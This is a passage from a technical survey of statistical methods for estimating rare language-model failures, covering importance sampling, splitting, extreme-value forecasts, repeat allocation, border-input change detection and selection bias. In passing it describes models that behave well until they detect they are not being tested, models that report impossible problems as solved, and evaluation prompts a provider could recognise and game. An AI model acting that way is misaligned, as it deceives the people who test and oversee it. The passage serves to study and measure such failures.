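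Parulekar and Liu also criticize how Wu and Hilton compared their methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the input searches often returned for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. When scoring estimates for a target, they used a formula fitted without that target. The adjustment still requires true probabilities for other targets, which someone evaluating a real model generally won't have.

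The replacement penalty stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When it penalized both errors about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks, while splitting suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem.

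The rarest reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² random inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Splitting in activation space can add further error, because the fitted distribution may have the wrong tails and the procedure can reach activations that no actual input produces. Nobody has yet shown that this method works on models with more than four layers or for failures longer than one token.

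*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of importance sampling that, like splitting, moves towards the failure in steps. The method cuts a response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. This preference grows stronger over ten steps, and a final calculation removes its effect from the estimated probabilities. The evaluator needs only the model's text, not its activations, but must be able to make the model continue a partly written response, which not every provider allows.

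They tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, and estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4 million ordinary responses contain, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Running it for twice as long still changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%, so these are reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

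The experiment also shows how much the results depend on the score. The texts that scored as hardest to read were often repetitive. One repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the readability formula counts the whole string as one very long word. For a failure that is either present or absent, such as a working recipe for a poison, Dorman and colleagues say the evaluator has to construct a smoother substitute score. If the substitute doesn't rise as outputs get closer to the real failure, the stages steer the search toward other outputs.

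### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during the evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, as they could be for an agent with access to real systems. Extrapolation, by contrast, can start from a sample with no failures.

Inputs that passed can still differ in their failure probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest value in a sample grows in a fairly regular way as the sample gets larger. Their forecast works as follows:

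1. The evaluator draws m inputs from the usage distribution and estimates the failure probability p of each.
2. Each p becomes a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a score, which the evaluator converts back into a probability. This is the forecast of the highest failure probability among n inputs.

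The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the sample was drawn from. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the points in step 3 eventually fall on a line, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

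Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% have a failure probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The last three rows assume that −ln p falls by the same factor each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

| Number of inputs | Highest failure probability to expect |
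|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test inputs would almost certainly have shown no failure. But the forecast is that a million inputs would include at least one that fails about once in fifteen attempts.

The same line can forecast the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. It can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n inputs gets one response, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of input i. This chance can be high even if no single input is very likely to fail.

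Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 questions meant to extract information about it. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 questions, or for up to 500,000 when predicting the chance of at least one failure. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which the evaluator can calculate without generating responses.

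The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The alternative fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
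| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts, with 86% within a factor of ten when 900 questions were used to predict the result for 90,000. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so it more often erred on the side of caution.

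A fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm because the model could give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 questions and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error in the highest failure probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude. These probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred responses, so the result doesn't show that the method is this accurate for much rarer failures.

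Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues' weighted responses could provide the failure probabilities with less. They tested this with 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using a random 30% to predict the worst failure probabilities among the rest. The predictions were close, but each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups. The test therefore involved predicting responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting responses to new requests.

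All these forecasts assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as test inputs. This was true by design in the experiments with dangerous substances, because the same instructions produced all 100,000 questions. In deployment, users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts after seeing which ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test inputs from past traffic or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when the distribution changes. Their deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than their tests, so a forecast for billions of uses must extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

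### What the evaluator needs to know

The methods differ in how much access they require to the tested model and how much the evaluator must know about its inputs.

| Approach | Access to the model | Knowledge of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Outputs are enough to weight inputs, but weighting responses requires token probabilities | How likely use is to produce each selected input |
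| Splitting | A graded score, usually from activations or token probabilities | How to change inputs while keeping them representative of use |
| Extrapolation | Token probabilities or many responses to each input | A random sample from use |

In practice, importance sampling often requires more access to the model than calculating the importance weights does. Wu and Hilton's searches used gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the output, and Angell and colleagues had to alter the model's activations. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read responses can still sample repeatedly and extrapolate from the results, if the budget allows.

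A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the input distribution, meaning the probability that a user will send any particular prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, because it assigns a probability to every text it could write. The estimate would then be a failure rate over generated prompts, and would apply to real use only to the extent that those prompts resemble real ones. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids calculating input probabilities, but it still needs representative inputs to fit its distribution of activations. Extrapolation requires the least knowledge of the input distribution, because it needs only a sample from it.

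### When a separate group of failing inputs is missed

Suppose a model has two unrelated groups of failing inputs. The first makes up 1 in a million uses, and the evaluator's method measures it well. The second makes up 10 in a million. It consists of questions that name a particular drug, and the model always answers them by recommending a lethal dose. The true failure rate is 11 in a million.

If importance sampling only searches around the first group, it gives an estimate of 0.000001, eleven times too low, with a small standard error. Taking a fifth of the draws from ordinary use makes the estimate unbiased, but in 10,000 tests, the 2,000 ordinary draws have only a 2% chance of including the drug. If one does, that failure has a weight of about five and raises the estimate to about 0.0005, 45 times too high.

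Splitting starts with 1,000 random inputs, and 99% of the time none of them names the drug. Later stages can reach the second group only if the score rises as inputs get closer to it. If the failure occurs only when the drug is named, similar questions that don't name it have ordinary scores, and the copies all gather around the first group. The product of the stages then looks like a complete estimate but covers only the first group. Extrapolating from activations has a similar weakness, because activations recorded on inputs that don't name the drug may not show what effect the name would have.

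A sample of 1,000 inputs for extrapolation would also usually include none that name the drug, so the line would be fitted only to other inputs. If those followed the earlier example, the highest failure probability forecast for a million inputs would be 0.065. But about ten of the million would name the drug, and the model would fail on all of them.

Wu and Hilton consider an extreme version of this problem, in which a model behaves well until it detects a clue that it is no longer being tested. They propose an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The quantity being estimated then includes the effect of the dangerous inputs, but the method still has to find those inputs or infer their effect from activations.

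The zero-failure bound is much looser, but it holds even if nobody finds the second group. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the total failure rate is below about 0.001 at 95% confidence, including failures nobody has thought of. An evaluator can report both this bound for all failures and a much lower estimate for the kinds of failure the chosen method could reach.

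## When the same input gives different responses

The 3/n bound assumes that each of the n tests uses a new input. An evaluator could instead run fewer inputs several times each. Whether that is a good use of the budget depends on how much the responses to one input differ, compared with how much the inputs differ from each other.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is a setting called the *temperature*, so lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest scores. If the best token's logit is 1 higher than the second best's, the best token is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so it should give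 the same response every time.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same input. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traced the differences to server load. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding errors. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the response builds on that token.

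Providers also keep changing the hardware and software behind a model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. They recorded the identifier that OpenAI attaches to each response to mark the configuration that produced it. Across 11,600 requests per name, they saw between 37 and 223 different identifiers, and none made up more than 19% of the total. OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers, so these counts don't show that the responses differed, but they make it risky to assume that two requests to the same name reach identical systems.

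An agent's responses can also vary because of its environment. The same web search can return different pages tomorrow, and one different click early on can change the final answer. The judge can be inconsistent too, although its randomness may matter less than its instructions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing one judge model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 moved its alignment score by at most 0.6 percentage points, while restructuring the judge's prompt moved the score by more than 5 points in one comparison. More repeats will average out the judge's randomness but won't correct errors caused by its prompt.

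### Repeats, wordings and inputs

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" ten times. Differences among the ten answers are variation between repeats. Also asking "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" adds variation between wordings, and asking about ibuprofen adds variation between inputs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, follows earlier work in separating these three kinds of variation, and states which of them each of its error margins covers.

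Wording can matter a great deal, as Angell and colleagues' rewordings of harmful requests showed. *GYROval* also cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, for 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, a pair of paraphrased prompts produced roughly opposite rankings of the tested models. An evaluator who plans to repeat each input anyway can use a new wording for each repeat, which averages over both wording and random variation in the responses without adding runs. The result then describes the question in all those wordings, which is usually closer to what users will send.

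Running a whole benchmark several times measures only how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. *Jais 3* (2026) tested an Arabic-centric model three times on every benchmark and found that almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation was on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points. This is useful for comparing two scores on those same questions. But a model that answers every question the same way each time would show no variation between runs, and could still get a very different score on another 100 questions.

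### Many inputs or many repeats

Suppose each input has its own failure probability, p, and an evaluation draws K inputs at random from use and samples m responses to each. For given K and m, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on two variances. The *between-input variance*, B, is the variance of p across inputs. The *within-input variance*, W, is the average across inputs of p(1 − p), the variance of a single response to an input with failure probability p.

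The share of failures among m responses to one input varies around p with an average variance of W/m, and p itself varies with variance B. The share for a randomly chosen input therefore has variance B + W/m. Averaging over K independent inputs divides this by K:

variance of the estimate = B/K + W/(Km).

Additional responses reduce the second term whether they come from new inputs or from repeating old ones, but only new inputs reduce the first. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 responses among inputs when B = 0.04 and W = 0.12. B and W add up to 0.16, the variance of a single test when the failure rate is 20%.

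| Inputs | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.064 |

If testing a new input takes no more work than repeating an old one, collecting one response per input is always the best way to estimate the failure rate. Ten responses to each of 100 inputs estimate the rate only about as precisely as single responses to 308 different inputs.

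An evaluator who treats those 1,000 responses as independent will report a standard error of 0.013 when the real one is 0.023. If the goal is to estimate the average over only those 100 inputs, 0.013 is too large, because the first term disappears and the standard error is √(0.12/1,000), or 0.011. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both mistakes on a set of coding problems. With five runs per problem, the usual interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

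New inputs are often expensive, since someone has to write the question, work out the correct answer or build the environment. Suppose a new input costs c times as much as one response, on top of the responses themselves. Each input then costs c + m, so the number of inputs that a budget can buy is proportional to 1/(c + m), and the variance is proportional to

(B + W/m) · (c + m) = Bc + W + Bm + Wc/m.

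Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m = √(c · W/B).

Zhou and colleagues give this rule. If W/B = 3 and a new input costs twelve times as much as a repeat, the best m is √(12 × 3), or six. A budget of 1,800 times the cost of a repeat then covers 100 inputs with six responses each, for a standard error of 0.0245. Spending the same budget on one response to each of 138 inputs would give 0.034. The number of responses per input can vary without much effect, since three or twelve would both give 0.026.

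### How much repetition has helped

The evaluator needs both W and B to use this formula, but one response per input is only enough to estimate their sum. Two responses per input are enough to separate them. The two responses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the average rate of disagreement is an estimate of W. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem for this reason.

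They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, with two prompts and five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Because so few problems had mixed results, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repetition became worthwhile once adding a problem took more resources than generating about 3.5 responses, and five runs were ideal only if it took as many resources as about 88. They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably increase W and make repetition more worthwhile.

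Repeating inputs may also help unusually little with coding problems. In the two-class example, by contrast, the model fails on unusual prompts a fifth of the time, and W is 6.6 times B. Running 50 random inputs twice would give a standard error of 0.0058, only slightly higher than the 0.0055 from running 100 inputs once.

Repetition helps most when comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of variance for a very large number of model pairs. If both models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out when their scores are compared. The remaining variance is mostly within-input, which repetition reduces.

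Suppose two versions of a model each have B = 0.04 and W = 0.12, and the difference between their failure probabilities on the same input has a variance of only 0.002. Using the same inputs for both versions reduces the standard error of the comparison by a factor of 1.15. Using separate inputs but taking ten responses to each reduces it by a factor of 1.75. Using the same inputs and taking ten responses to each reduces it by a factor of 3.5. Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. With separate questions and single answers, two typical models would have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Sharing questions or averaging answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

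Another reason to repeat is that a benchmark has a fixed number of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a budget among questions, wordings and repeats on the MMLU exam benchmark. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first, then new wordings once all 200 available questions were in use. A plan with a single wording and no repeats stopped improving at that point because there was nothing left to run.

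Repeating tasks can also narrow the stated margin of error. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to set an upper limit on the possible error. Its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%, using 1,100 responses per configuration on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark.

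### Repeating one suspect input

Repeating an input is the right design when the evaluator already suspects that input. Suppose a user reports that a chatbot once recommended a lethal dose in response to a certain question. Testing other questions would provide almost no evidence about that report. If the question produces the failure with probability 0.05, the evaluator needs to ask it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048).

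If all 59 repeats pass, the 3/n bound puts the failure probability of this question, in this wording and at these settings, below about 5%. That could still mean many failures a day if thousands of people ask it daily. The bound also requires each response to be newly generated. Some services store a response and return it again when they receive the same request, in which case the 59 repeats would count as only one test.

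If testers don't suspect a particular input, they should spread their tests across many inputs, even when the goal is just to find a failure. In the two-class example, 100 random inputs with one response each have a 26% chance of showing a failure. Ten random inputs with ten responses each have a 17% chance, because most of the repeats go to inputs that hardly ever fail.

### Choosing which prompt to repeat

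An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can repeat some more often than others. Neyman allocation, which *Position* applies to single questions, gives a prompt that fails half the time five times as many repeats as one that fails 1% of the time. That split is right for estimating the average failure rate across the set, but deciding which prompts the model handles reliably requires a different split.

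In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose which prompts to repeat so they can estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. For each prompt they keep a *beta distribution*, a curve with two parameters, α and β, that shows how likely each possible pass probability is, from 0 to 1. Each pass adds 1 to α and shifts the curve toward 1, while each failure adds 1 to β and shifts it toward 0. The curve narrows as results accumulate.

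The evaluator can use this curve to calculate g, the probability that a prompt's pass probability is above the threshold. The variance of the number of prompts above the threshold is the sum of g(1 − g) over all prompts, so a prompt adds most to the uncertainty when g is near one half. Before each test, the method calculates how much one more response to each prompt is expected to reduce that prompt's g(1 − g), then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. The table gives three examples for a threshold of 0.9 and a starting curve that treats all pass probabilities as equally likely.

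| Record so far | Probability of being above 0.9 | Expected reduction from one more test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 passes in 10 | 0.0003 | less than 0.0003 |
| 3 passes in 3 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 20 passes in 20 | 0.89 | 0.0025 |

The next test goes to the prompt with three passes. The prompt that passes half the time is almost certainly below the threshold, so it gets no more tests, even though it would get the most under the rule for averages.

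This calculation weighs the two possible outcomes by each prompt's pass probability, which has to be estimated. The "greedy" version uses the average of the curve, while the other version draws a value at random from the curve (Thompson sampling). Greedy selection did slightly better in the experiments, perhaps because a prompt with few responses has a wide curve and so tends to be chosen even without random draws.

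Kher and colleagues compared both with a method that repeats all prompts equally often. On two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), the greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer responses for an equally accurate count. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed no fewer responses at a threshold of 0.95. The tested model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time, and confirming that a refusal probability is above 0.95 takes many repeats, so choosing which requests to repeat helped little. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the greedy version needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

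These savings apply to counts above a threshold, not to average failure rates. The two agent benchmarks also had only 15 and 27 prompts. The statistical model treats the prompts as a fixed set, so its uncertainty estimates leave out the variance between inputs. If the judge is random too, the pass probability describes the tested model and the judge together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a Bayesian rule to the related decision of when to stop repeating a prompt or a group of prompts.

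The repeated runs also revealed things that a single run had hidden. In one run on GAIA, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly, but the most likely number of questions with a pass probability above 0.9 was only six. On JailbreakBench, the model almost certainly had at least one harmful request that it refused less than 2% of the time. On ALFWorld, two of the four tasks that the agent failed in a single run were tasks that it completed in at least 10 of 15 attempts. (Simply picking the prompt with the worst observed result would exaggerate how bad that prompt is.)

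### Border inputs

Variation between repeats can also help an evaluator detect whether a provider has quietly changed a model. Earlier methods needed a lot of text for this. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and compared features such as tone and variety of vocabulary. Their statistical test could tell the models apart, but repeating such a check every hour would be expensive.

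Chauvin and colleagues need only the first token of a few very short responses. They look for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near 0, an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, while a border input with two tied tokens produces each about half the time.

Suppose an update raises the score of one token by 0.01 relative to another. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the update for two prompts, one where the tokens were tied and one where the first was already one unit ahead.

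| Temperature | Tied tokens | First token one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 0.731 → 0.733 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.99995 → 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | no visible change |
| 0.001 | 0.500 → 0.99995 | no visible change |

At a temperature of 1, both prompts are nearly useless. As the temperature falls, a tiny change in score eventually causes a complete change in behaviour on the tied prompt but has no effect on the other.

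The Fisher information that one response gives about the gap between the two scores explains why. It equals p(1 − p)/T², the formula for a test item with discrimination 1/T. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the information grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token is ahead by a gap d, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−d/T), much faster than T², so the information goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and for small changes anywhere in the model, provided the change shifts the tied scores by different amounts, which nearly every possible change does.

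Exact ties should almost never occur between scores that can take any value, but they do occur in practice because computers round the scores, and probably also because of small differences between runs on the servers. To find ties, the evaluator sends random single-token prompts at the lowest temperature, up to three times each, and keeps those that produce different outputs. A prompt with two tied tokens gives the same output m times in a row with probability (½)ᵐ⁻¹, so two draws miss half of the border inputs and three miss a quarter. If a share f of the prompts are border inputs, finding one takes an average of 4/f responses with two draws and 4/f − ⅔ with three, which is only slightly fewer. Four draws are better than three only if more than three quarters of the prompts are border inputs.

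The evaluator then runs each border input 50 times as a reference. A later check runs five border inputs three times each and measures how far the share of each output has moved from the reference. If nothing has changed, an input with two equally likely outputs would still give the same output all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five inputs would do so in only about one check in 1,000. In the experiments, collecting ten responses from each of five border inputs also worked better than collecting fifty from one.

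Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by further training, deleting some of the parameters or adding noise. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Border inputs scored 0.90 with hourly checks that would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only the model's text scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of further training on one example.

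They then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The selection favored cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for expensive models. Two endpoints hid the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and the method can't work there because the evaluator never sees the first token.

For an earlier test of monitoring, they searched a separate set of 93 endpoints for border inputs and kept 53 that had them. Daily checks over 23 days found lasting changes on eight of these endpoints. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes, in which requests for an older Mistral model began going to a completely different model. A similar replacement may explain two others. Nobody outside the providers knows whether the remaining five were real changes, or how many changes the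 checks missed.

### A changed model is not necessarily a worse one

A border input is a random fragment of text with no right answer, so neither of the tied tokens is better than the other. When the tie breaks, the evaluator learns only that the scores have changed. An update that fixes a safety problem breaks ties just as easily as a switch to a cheaper, less accurate version of the model. The size of the shift doesn't indicate quality either, because at a low temperature a tiny change in the scores is enough to move the output from an even split between two tokens to a single token.

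Whether a model has become worse may depend on the task. Dima and colleagues cite a study that compared two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart, and found that performance had improved on some tasks and declined on others. Measuring such differences requires inputs from those tasks and a judge who can mark the responses.

A test that raises no alarm is also limited evidence that the model is unchanged. If a provider adds a separate filter that blocks only medical questions, the model's first token on a random fragment will stay the same. A change that affects only part of the traffic is also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at its peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If a fault like that always produced the first of two tied tokens, the token's overall share would rise only from 50% to 58%.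 Even an evaluator who knew what to look for would need about 360 responses to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who recognizes the test prompts could also adjust a new version to respond to them as the old one did.

Whether a safety claim is true is a separate question from whether the system people now use is the one the claim was about. Border inputs help answer the second question, and an alarm is a good reason to repeat the tests behind the claim. Those tests need far more responses than the check that raised the alarm, which used 15 responses of one token each. Finding out whether the failure rate has doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 100, takes about 4,000 inputs drawn at random from actual use.

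## When the inputs are chosen by looking at the model's answers

Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending random prompts and keeping those the model has answered in more than one way. Many other designs use the tested model's responses to decide what to test next, including adaptive ability tests, searches for failures, and Neyman allocation based on a pilot. This can save a lot of testing, but the responses that led an evaluator to pick an input are a poor guide to how the model usually responds to it.

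### The worst-looking input

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 inputs ten times each, and the model has a 0.1 probability of failing on each run. A given input has only a 1.3% chance of failing at least four times in ten, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.9872¹⁰⁰, or about 72%. On average, the input with the most failures fails in 39% of its runs, nearly four times its true failure probability. This share is too high because the evaluator picked the input for its unlucky results and then used those same results to calculate the share.

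Some inputs usually do fail more often than others. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 inputs ten times, where 95 fail with probability 0.1 and five with probability 0.4, and keeps every input that failed at least four times. On average, this selects about three of the five worse inputs and one of the others. The selected inputs fail in 47% of these runs on average, but their true average failure probability is 32%. The selection therefore finds inputs that fail more often than most, but it overstates how often they fail.

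The remedy is to use the first responses only to choose inputs, then collect fresh responses to those inputs. The fresh responses will fail 32% of the time on average, which is the true rate for these inputs. This fully corrects the exaggeration if the model hasn't changed, but it requires extra tests. The result still isn't the failure rate in actual use, because the selected inputs are the worst ones.

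The same effect can make a useless patch look successful. In the two-class example, suppose a developer collects prompts from real use that each produced a failure, applies a patch that does nothing, and runs each prompt once more. Two thirds of the collected prompts are unusual ones, which fail again with probability 0.2, and the rest hardly ever fail again. About 13% of the prompts fail the second time, so the patch seems to have fixed 87% of the failures. Running the old model again on the same prompts would also give about 13%, which would show the developer that nothing had improved.

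Choosing the best of several methods exaggerates its gain in the same way. For example, the 40% gain reported for the best of nine active testing rules would probably shrink on new data.

### Separate inputs for searching and testing

Collecting new responses corrects for luck in the original ones, but an evaluator who searched through many wordings also needs new wordings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treated the two separately in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*. In debate distillation, developers train a weaker model, the verifier, on transcripts of debates between stronger models so that it can judge later debates better. Wang and colleagues asked whether this training could improve the verifier's answers to the questions developers monitor while making its answers to related, unchecked questions worse.

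In one of their examples, the debate is about which letter a character in a story never received, and the unmonitored question asks on what day a package arrived. The audit compares the probability that the verifier assigns to the right answer before and after training. A *counterexample* is a paraphrase of the unmonitored question for which this probability falls by more than a set amount, relative to the gain on the monitored question. The audit has two stages:

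1. A language model writes 100 paraphrases in one batch, as varied as possible. If any of them is a counterexample, the auditor reports it and stops.
2. Otherwise, two language models each write up to 100 new paraphrases, one at a time and independently of the search. From these, the auditor calculates a lower bound on the share of such paraphrases that show no damage.

If the first t fresh paraphrases all pass, the 95% lower bound on the share that pass is 0.05^(1/t). That is 74% after ten and 97% after 100, which is the 3/n bound in another form. A single failure sets the bound to zero. The auditor can check the bound after each paraphrase and stop at any point without raising the chance of error above 5%, because the bound can exceed the true share only if every paraphrase so far has passed and a run that long had a probability of 5% or less.

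The 100 paraphrases from the search can't count towards this bound. The language model wrote them together and was told to make them differ, so they aren't independent draws from any distribution.

A counterexample found in the search doesn't need to be retested, because the audit reads the verifier's probabilities directly and the same paraphrase would give the same result. An auditor who could only see sampled answers would have to repeat the test. But the number of questions with a counterexample depends on how long the search runs, and a longer search could raise it but not lower it. With a 20-billion-parameter verifier, Wang and colleagues found counterexamples for 90 of 222 questions after training on honest debates, and for 103 after training on debates in which one side tried to mislead the verifier about the unmonitored question.

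The difference of 13 questions is modest, but average accuracy ranks the two verifiers in the opposite order. The verifier trained on misleading debates answered more of the unmonitored questions correctly, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it to the one trained on honest debates.

The lower bound applies only to paraphrases like those the two language models write. If users' wordings follow a different distribution, the bound must be lowered by the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same set of wordings. The audit can't measure that difference.

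### Retesting on another day

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other is impossible because they changed a value or an assumption. In the first round, two newer Anthropic models rejected far more of the impossible problems than their predecessors did. Yang and Wang collected new responses about a day later. The table shows how many of the 30 impossible problems each model rejected.

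| Model | First run | Repeats | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23 | 26 and 29 | 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | none | 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 29 and 28 | 27 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | none | 0 of 16 |

The gap between the Sonnet models remained, though a usage limit cut the Sonnet 5 run short. The planned test of that gap used only ten problems, and the difference was not statistically significant on the seven where both models replied. The gap between the Opus models nearly disappeared.

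Bad luck in sampling can't plausibly explain Opus 5's fall from an average of 26 to 12, which would be practically impossible if its responses were independent and nothing had changed. Something that affected the whole run probably changed, although the prompts, the reported model name and the software were the same. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether Opus 5 varies more from run to run than the first three runs suggested. The fresh test revealed a problem but didn't correct it, because nobody knows whether 12 or 26 better describes the model people use.

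### Stopping when the results look decisive

An evaluator can also select results by choosing when to stop. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails at most 10% of the time, and the true rate is exactly 10%. If the evaluator runs 20 tests and then calculates a p-value, there is a 4.3% chance that the p-value will be below 0.05 and wrongly count against the claim. If the evaluator instead calculates a p-value after every test and stops as soon as one is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive within those 20 tests is 9.1%. That chance keeps rising with more tests, and an evaluator willing to continue indefinitely is certain to reject the true claim eventually.

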